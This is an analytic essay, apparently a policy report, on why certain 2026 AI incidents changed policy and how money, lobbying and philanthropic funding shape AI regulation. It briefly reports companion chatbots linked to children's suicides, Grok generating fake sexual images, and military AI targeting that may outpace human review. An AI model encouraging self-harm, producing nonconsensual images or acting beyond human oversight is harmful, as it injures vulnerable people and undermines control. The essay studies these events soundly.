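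The California senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, in January 2025. It was a response to the first case and predated the second, which became public while the legislature was still considering the bill. Newsom signed it that October. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children regularly that they are talking to software. The two cases fit the pattern in research cited by DeLeo and colleagues, in which single events tended not to open policy windows and experience of a problem had to build up first.

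The parents' stories may have mattered as much as the facts. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes an experiment with emails to American state legislators. The legislators engaged with stories as much as with expert information, and with emails about AI's social and ethical effects as much as with those about economics and geopolitics. A legislator who opens an email may still not vote for a bill, but the result suggests that a campaign with a personal story can compete with an industry's technical advice.

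Even here, the strongest proposal failed. On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or pose other dangers. He feared that the bill could become a general ban on chatbots for minors. Congress has done less. It held a hearing with bereaved parents in September 2025, but in December 2026 Newsweek still listed the protection of minors among the aims of bills waiting in committee. In Europe, where the deaths were foreign news, the European Parliament passed a non-binding call in November 2025 for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions.

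### Why Grok's images led to a ban

Grok's images led to binding rules faster than any other event in the table. The British government could bring an existing offence into force. The EU was already amending the AI Act, and its negotiators added a ban on AI tools that generate such images. The Commission's November 2025 proposal had contained no such ban, and the scandal began a few weeks later, so the claim that Grok caused the change passes a hoop test.

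An earlier case shows that harm alone was not enough to change policy. In September 2023, more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo learned that boys had used an AI app to make fake nude pictures of them. EU negotiators were then settling the AI Act's original list of bans, so a law was open for amendment in 2023 too, but they did not add a ban on these apps.

By 2026, campaigners had spent longer demanding bans, and England's children's commissioner had called for one in April 2025. Grok also produced far more images, and did so on X, where journalists and politicians could see them. The comparison can't separate the effects of campaigners' organisation from those of scale, but it shows that a new kind of harm doesn't always bring a ban as soon as legislators hear of it.

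The United States was slower to impose binding rules. In January 2026 the Senate voted to let victims sue. A requirement that platforms remove such images within 48 hours of a complaint took effect that May, but Congress had set the date a year earlier, so the Grok incident did not cause it.

### Break-ins that hurt nobody

The break-ins of 2026 became public mainly because AI companies disclosed them, as with Mythos, the best-documented case. The harm was technical and hard for most people to picture.

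The safety coalition had been asking for outside audits and incident reports for years, so its proposals were ready. The September accord adopted the audits, but only as a voluntary promise. The British amendment could go further if Parliament passes it. The EU had the least to do, since the AI Act already required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents.

DeLeo and colleagues warn that many measures passed after a disaster only reinforce existing arrangements, so they are not evidence that a government has learned anything. The accord fits that description fairly well, since the companies were already taking some of its steps. The EU's ban on sexual-image tools did change existing arrangements, because it made a product illegal.

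### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab. *Challenging the Pentagon's Push for Weaponized AI* (Friends Committee on National Legislation, 2026) reports at least 168 deaths, and Small Wars Journal (2026) reports 175. More than 160 members of Congress demanded an explanation.

This was the most severe of the six events, so it should have had the largest effect if severity decided policy. Organised groups were also campaigning on the issue. Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for legal limits on autonomous weapons, had existed since 2013, and the Friends Committee, a Quaker lobby, joined it. In May and June 2026, senators introduced six bills on military AI, which Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares.

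In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put many of these ideas into its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require that people can supervise and stop the systems it covers, and that the systems keep records of how they select targets. It would also create a register of failures and near misses, and forbid letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Rocco welcomed the draft for Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, so part of the safety coalition was involved too.

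But the strike's influence on the draft is hard to establish. Most of the draft's content predates the strike. A 2023 Pentagon directive already required "appropriate levels of human judgment", and members of both parties sought the nuclear ban that same year. Just Security lists other reasons for the senators' interest, including two that began before the strike: the military's use of Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on its models.

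The draft bill includes Senator Mark Kelly's provision on human control, which O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) describe in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, but the same committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. Kelly voted against the whole bill, objecting to its cost and to the administration's lack of transparency about the war. As of mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had cleared only the committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. That month, the Center for American Progress was still asking for guardrails in the final text, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026).

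One obstacle was doubt about what had gone wrong. American forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what they could process before they had Maven, their AI targeting software. Critics worried that the software worked faster than people could check, and witnesses repeated this concern at a September hearing covered in Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). But Just Security notes that nobody had publicly attributed the strike to an AI error, and that commanders had reportedly bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. If that is right, a rule requiring human judgement might not have saved the school, because people had already chosen to go ahead despite the warnings. The record-keeping rules would at least have made it easier to find out what went wrong.

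The Pentagon controls most of the evidence, and its investigation was still open in November. A court can order a company accused of harming a child to hand over documents, but here the accused institution was investigating itself. The families lived in a country at war with the United States, so they had little chance of testifying to Congress as American parents did.

Responding to Minab would also have required a government to restrain its own forces in wartime. The EU's interior ministries had resisted limits on police facial recognition for a similar reason, but accepted bans that mainly affected companies. After the Minab strike, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved away from restraint and announced a new command for autonomous warfare. The EU had no obvious law to amend, since the AI Act excludes military systems.

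### Does public attention move policymakers?

The best statistical study of the link between public attention and American AI policy, *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024), uses data from 2017 to 2019, before all six events. Schiff collected 4.9 million public messages on Twitter with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Schiff used keywords to identify which messages dealt with innovation, ethics or competition with other countries, then used time-series models to test whether a rise in one group's messages went with a rise in another's.

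| Subject | Congress's messages in an average week | Extra messages when public attention rose | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI messages | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 4% | 0.733 |

The rise is one standard deviation, a typical swing in the weekly number of public messages. The p-value is the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if none existed, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Congress had much less effect on the public, about 2%. A second model that also included earlier weeks gave similar results.

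Schiff concludes that the public led policymakers' attention to AI in general but had no special role in their attention to its ethical implications. The second finding is better evidence against a special role for the public than against any role at all, because an effect of 13% is not much smaller than one of 20%, and with so few congressional messages a real link could easily go undetected.

People who use the hashtag #AI are also an unrepresentative sample of the public, since many of them probably work with the technology or follow it closely. The models leave out focusing events, so if a scandal made both voters and politicians tweet in the same week, it would look like the public had influenced the politicians. Tweets also show only attention, which may never lead to a law.

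The share of Congress's AI messages about ethics grew from almost zero to about half over the study's three years, while the share of the public's rose only from about 5% or 6% to 8%, so something other than the online public was drawing politicians' attention to ethics. Advocates and academics are likely candidates, though Schiff did not measure their influence.

### Support and salience

In a Quinnipiac University poll reported by Newsweek, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% distrusted the leaders of AI companies. More than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

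These figures measure support but not salience, which is whether people care enough about AI to change how they vote. Suppose 91 voters in 100 want guardrails but only two would abandon a candidate over them. The candidate can safely ignore the other 89 and listen to a donor instead. A pollster can measure salience by asking people to name the country's most important problem, or to rank AI against prices and health care. Newsweek quotes no Quinnipiac questions of either kind.

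There are signs that voters care more about AI than they used to. Senator Bernie Sanders said after the November 2026 elections that AI had become a major campaign issue across the country, and members of both parties announced a House caucus on AI safety. But Sanders wants a pause in advanced AI, so he has a reason to stress voters' concern, and politicians risk little by joining a caucus. The evidence would be stronger if candidates lost seats over AI while voters in similar districts kept candidates who shared their views on it.

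Incidents may matter because they draw attention to AI risk for a few weeks, giving a prepared group a chance to get a decision. Public support for regulation can't explain why one incident changed policy and another did not, because it was high throughout. Nearly four in five Britons favoured an AI regulator, but ministers still dropped their bill.

### Organisation or severity?

*After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law. The 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island had less concrete results, because its effects were hard to see and nuclear politics was already polarised. Neither accident killed anyone outright, so death tolls do not explain the difference.

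Severity doesn't explain the AI cases any better. Minab killed the most people but had produced no law by mid-October, while Grok's images killed nobody and led to a ban. Counting feared harm as well as actual harm would help to explain the reaction to ChatGPT and the break-ins. But people's fears depend partly on who has been warning them, so this version of the severity claim is hard to separate from Birkland's.

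Organisation is a better explanation, since none of the six events changed policy without a group ready to use it. But Minab shows that organisation is not sufficient. DeLeo and colleagues give another example in school shootings, which attract enormous attention but seldom change American policy, because on such divisive issues each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. Who must obey the new rule also seems to matter. The binding measures that followed these events fell mostly on companies, and the one event for which the remedy was to limit a government's own forces had the least effect.

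Six famous events cannot show why some incidents change policy and others don't, because an event often becomes famous when an organised group takes it up. The table leaves out incidents that nobody used, such as the wrongful arrests that, Schiff found, federal documents rarely mentioned. For a fairer test, researchers could draw incidents at random from the AI Incident Database, a public archive with more than a thousand entries. They could record how severe each incident was and whether any group had campaigned on it, and only then check whether policy changed.

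## How far do money and lobbying explain who wins?

An advocacy group needs paid staff to take advantage of an AI incident, so money could explain much of what looks like good organisation. But the better-funded side has lost several prominent fights over AI, including a congressional primary in which the safety coalition spent more. These losses count against the capture account's stronger claim that resources determine policy. Companies' resources seem to have had more effect on what the rules require than on who wins elections.

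Companies employ most of the people who lobby on AI in Washington. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites a count in which the number of AI lobbyists rose by 120% in 2023, with industry organisations hiring 85% of them. A head count is only a rough guide to influence, because it gives a lobbyist who occasionally mentions AI the same weight as one who works on nothing else. Public statements are also an unreliable guide to what these lobbyists want, since Wei and colleagues report that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private.

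### Pledged, raised and spent

The rival camps also spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Many super PACs have an affiliated non-profit that does not have to name its donors.

The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its main donors are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Its main opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. A smaller group on Public First's side raises money from technology workers, unions and parents (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*).

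Headlines often mix up money that groups have announced, received and spent.

| Group | Announced or hoped for | Received | Spent on campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and affiliates | Over $140 million (April 2026) | $75.8 million in three super PACs (July) | $24.7 million by July, then about $10 million on the general election |
| Public First and affiliates | Over $80 million (June) | Includes $20 million from Anthropic | $16.6 million by late June |
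| Guardrails Alliance | $15 million (June) | $11.7 million (October) | At least $612,000 |
| Meta's committees | No total announced | At least $65 million | $1.9 million by June |

Leading the Future's announced total comes from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The lower figure for what its super PACs received comes from Citation Needed, a newsletter by the researcher Molly White that tracks election filings. The difference is probably pledges and money held by the network's non-profit arm. Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

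Public First Action, the non-profit behind the Public First network, supplied its own fundraising total, which Axios reported in *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The figure for its super PACs' spending comes from OpenSecrets, a campaign-finance research group, as reported by WYSU (2026).

The two sides were much closer in spending than in fundraising. Leading the Future spent roughly $35 million on congressional candidates. Safety groups had spent $48 million by mid-October, according to Curi, though that figure includes individuals' donations. Leading the Future finished the elections with just over $20 million left.

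Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in gifts from AI developers, their leaders and investors. That total combines both sides, but other sources allow a rough breakdown. Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman gave $75 million to Leading the Future. Meta put another $65 million into two committees, according to the tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. On the safety side, Anthropic gave $20 million and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million.

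If the centre counted all of these gifts, about 78% of its total came from the industry side and at least 12% from the safety side, and the remaining $19 million or so could have come from either. Meta's contribution is the least certain to be included, because the centre does not name Meta alongside the total. Without it, the identified gifts come to $75 million from the industry side and $21 million from the safety side.

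Neither network is fully open about its money. The same tracker lists $30 million that Public First Action received from undisclosed sources. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Anthropic gave to Public First Action on the condition that the money not be spent on elections, but the gift can pay for other work and so free up unrestricted money for campaigns.

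### The races both sides entered

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher.

Leading the Future thus kept one opponent out of Congress, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. The network's money may not have decided the race, since Public First spent nearly twice as much and still lost. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", which is plausible, though a losing candidate would also want to believe it.

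The table shows this race and four others that involved AI money. The figures for the last three come from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Race | Industry-side money | Safety-side money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Bores | $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | None listed | Graham lost |
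| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary | $612,000 against Buckhout in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th | None listed | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd | None listed | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost the general election |

White puts the South Carolina spending lower, at nearly $4.1 million. By either figure, it was the most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general election race.

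The four candidates who lost in November were all Republicans. Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats and were heading for at least 258 House seats, according to projections cited in *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026). Safety money was on the winning side in Colorado and the losing side in Alabama, and the national swing could explain both results. To isolate the effect of the money, researchers would have to compare these candidates with Republicans in similar seats where neither network spent money.

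The results also don't show what voters think of AI rules. Both networks' advertisements mostly left AI out and focused on immigration, Trump and health care, according to Particle's *AI-Backed PACs Flood 2026 Primaries With Cash While Avoiding AI in Ads*. Voters did reject data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, but someone who opposes a data centre because of electricity bills may have no view on how governments should test models.

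### Why a win rate proves little

Leading the Future follows a model that the cryptocurrency industry developed. That industry's main super PAC network, Fairshake, said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the races by how close they were and shows that Fairshake's side won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

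If the money had no effect, all 74 favourites won, and the other 18 races were coin tosses, Fairshake would have expected 74 + 9 = 83 wins out of 92, or 90%. By White's count, it won 84. A network can therefore reach a very high win rate just by choosing safe candidates. It may have good reasons to do so, since a small gift can reward a friendly legislator or start a relationship with a new one.

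A low win rate can also understate a super PAC's influence, because the PAC may sway legislators it never attacks. White argues that much of the crypto industry's power in Congress came from fear of its spending. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor who donated to the safety side, told Curi that the motive was to stop a "deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" from frightening politicians into silence.

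There is some evidence that a threat can work before anyone spends money. In 2023 Horowitz announced that his firm would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials understood the announcement as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

By 2026, though, Leading the Future had attacked very few opponents as a warning to others. Citation Needed's figures show that it had spent about $8 million on attacks by July, all against Democrats and almost all against Bores. The network then became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) uses election filings and independent race ratings to show that by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

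A month after Bores's defeat, members of both parties introduced the strict FRONTIER Act. This is weak evidence that legislators were unafraid of Leading the Future, because the bill would also override some state laws, as the network wanted. Interviews with legislators who considered an AI bill and dropped it would be better evidence, as would a comparison of how many AI bills vulnerable and safe members sponsored before and after the network launched in August 2025.

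### Information, agendas and jobs

Wei and colleagues count a policy as regulatory capture only if it harms the public interest and industry influence caused it, so a policy is not captured merely because companies like it. They conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mainly with American policy experts from government, universities and civil society. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models.

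| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influence on academics | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Agenda-setting means steering which problems officials discuss and which solutions they consider normal. Interviewees gave the example of companies telling policymakers that regulation would mean losing the race with China. They also mentioned companies' own safety policies, which can become the template for a law. SB 53's safety frameworks follow such policies, but safety groups wanted them too, so the resemblance doesn't show that companies captured the law.

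Companies also control much of the information that officials need. Interviewees complained that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that developers did not say what was in their training data. Another tactic is to move the debate into technical details, where companies have more expertise than campaigners.

Companies can also gain influence when people move between jobs in government and industry, often called the revolving door. One interviewee recalled that a senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, left to work for Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Interviewees disagreed about how much such moves mattered at the time, but some expected more of them once there were rules to enforce.

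Research funding influences policy less directly. University researchers often need companies' computers to study large models, which can push them towards questions that interest those companies. A company can also promote academics who already agree with it.

Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about its influence, mainly fearing that it would lead to weak rules or none. Only three interviews covered the older idea that large companies want strict rules to keep out competitors. The counts measure how often experts raised a channel of influence, which may differ from how well it works. The researchers also showed interviewees a list of mechanisms before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some answers. The low score for donations dates from well before Leading the Future existed.

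Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, are more alarmed. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture from earlier research and media reports, then searched 100 news articles by hand and found 249 instances. The two most common categories were influencing how people discuss AI and evading existing law or interpreting it contentiously. The usual justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires restraint. They conclude that policymakers and the public should treat capture as an emergency.

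Their count shows how widely journalists report such behaviour, but a company can use a mechanism and still lose. Wei and colleagues' definition requires evidence that industry influence caused a harmful outcome, which a news article describing an instance may not provide.

In *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2026) make a theoretical argument based on Kingdon's idea of the policy entrepreneur. They describe an ideal type, the "super" policy entrepreneur, and argue that large technology companies come close to it. Such a company works in all three of Kingdon's streams, at every stage from setting the agenda to carrying out a policy, and in many policy areas at once. It can therefore use policy windows and also change how they arise.

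Anthropic is much younger than the companies usually called Big Tech, but its actions in 2026 fit the description. It drew attention to a problem by announcing Mythos, circulated its own draft bill and gave $20 million to a political group. If one company can act in all three of Kingdon's streams, they are less independent than the theory assumes. Khanal and colleagues also stress that institutions and politics limit what these companies achieve, and the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic are an example.

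### What companies tell regulators

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, the November 2026 study of public comments, tested one form of information capture more directly. If companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, their comments should contain more evidence than other commenters'. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared comments of equal length.

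Companies cited fewer sources than every other group except private individuals. Civil-society groups and universities included more than twice as many citations as companies did, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often. Trade associations cited far more law and government material than companies, which suggests that companies leave the formal argument to their associations.

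Many commenters also cited their own work. Just 38 of them, from companies, universities, campaign groups and trade associations, accounted for 55% of self-citations. When companies cited themselves, 64% of the references were to preprints, which have not been peer reviewed.

The researchers conclude that comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture. That conclusion is reasonable for information that carries citations, but a company's most valuable information may need none, such as how its own model behaves in tests. The researchers also left out supplementary attachments and did not measure whether regulators acted on what they read. Officials can acknowledge a comment without following it. The study cites Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that the binding text did not change in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment.

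### Money and staff on the safety side

The safety coalition uses several of the same channels. Its best-known funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which Curi describes as having close ties to many AI executives, especially at Anthropic. Coefficient Giving said in its *Request for Proposals* that it expected its AI governance spending to keep growing in 2026.

Staff move between Coefficient Giving and the groups it funds. In July 2026 it hired its first head of public policy, Caleb Watney, who had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that works on AI among other subjects. *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) says Coefficient Giving was an early supporter of the institute and praises the institute's "incredible track record of counterfactual policy impact". Counterfactual impact means change that would not otherwise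 have happened, which is the hardest kind to prove. A funder judging its own grantee also has the same motive to exaggerate as a lobbyist reporting to a client.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service says it pays fellows $78,000 to over $190,000 a year to work for one or two years in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. It lists the White House, the Commerce Department and Senate committees among its placements. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, argues that fellows should not work on policies in which their funders have an interest.

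In October 2023, Jason Matheny, president of the think tank RAND, told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members prioritize AI risk. Matheny had also sat on Horizon's advisory board.

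The claim fits the timing of President Biden's order of 30 October, which is necessary for it to be true but doesn't prove it. But Matheny was describing his own organisation's success to its staff, and "informed" could mean anything from supplying a threshold to confirming what officials already believed. A RAND draft containing unusual wording from the order would be much stronger evidence.

Supporters of these programmes can fairly reply that government lacks technical experts, and that most philanthropists don't make money from the rules they promote. To remedy capture, Wei and colleagues recommend funding that is independent of industry. But a funder with close ties to one developer's leaders is only partly independent, and a donor with no financial stake can still be wrong about what the public needs. Wei and colleagues' interviews, which RAND's own research-ethics committee approved,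 asked only about industry influence, so an equivalent study of philanthropic influence would be useful.

### Where the richer side won and lost

If capture by wealthy interests alone explained who wins, the richer side would usually win. The record is mixed, and in some fights both sides had wealthy backers. The entries for public attention are rough judgements.

| Fight | Result for companies | Public attention | Were companies united? | Position of key officials |
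|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Most won, through a veto | High | Mostly | The governor agreed with the critics |
| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Supporters lost, 99 to 1 | High by the end | Mostly | Republican governors and some senators opposed it |
| Nvidia's H20 chip, 2025 | Nvidia lost in April and won in July | Moderate | No | The Commerce Department changed its mind |
| EU delay to high-risk rules, 2026 | European industry won | Low | Mostly | The Commission proposed the delay |
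| Order on frontier models, May 2026 | Opponents won a twelve-day delay | Moderate | No | Senior officials disagreed |
| Export controls on Anthropic, June 2026 | Anthropic lost for 18 days | Low when officials decided | No | The Commerce Department imposed them |

Public attention explains some of these results. The EU postponed duties that few voters had heard of, as Culpepper's theory of quiet politics would predict, and the proposed ban on state laws failed after it became widely known. But most companies won the highly public fight over SB 1047, and Anthropic lost because of a private letter that the public heard about only afterwards.

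Divisions between companies explain less about who wins, since companies have failed to get what they wanted even when they largely agreed. Most large developers wanted to override state laws in 2025 but lost. In May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the order that Trump postponed. A split can still make one company easier to isolate, as Amazon's reported warnings about Anthropic's models may have done in June.

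The positions of key officials fit the outcomes of these cases best. Companies won when the deciding officials agreed with them, and lost when officials with their own reasons to disagree had the power to act. This explanation can be circular, because anyone who makes a decision can be said to have wanted it. It is stronger for governors and security officials, who had an interest in protecting state powers and controlling exports long before these disputes. It explains less about SB 1047, because Newsom's view of the bill became clear only when he vetoed it.

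Money can also influence which officials hold those positions. Campaign Legal Center argues that the gifts the AI industry began making to Trump's new administration in late 2024 clearly won the industry favorable policies. The gifts came too late to explain Trump's promise to revoke Biden's order, but they could have helped companies shape what replaced it.

Industry capture is a more persuasive explanation of how much rules cost companies than of who wins each fight. Apart from the controls on Anthropic, American developers have so far faced mostly voluntary checks and inexpensive disclosure duties. But the Senate's 60-vote threshold would produce weak federal law even without lobbying. The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models are stronger evidence against capture, because the EU imposed them over industry objections and kept them on schedule in 2026. A costly American law would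 now be less decisive evidence against capture, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both asking Congress for binding rules.
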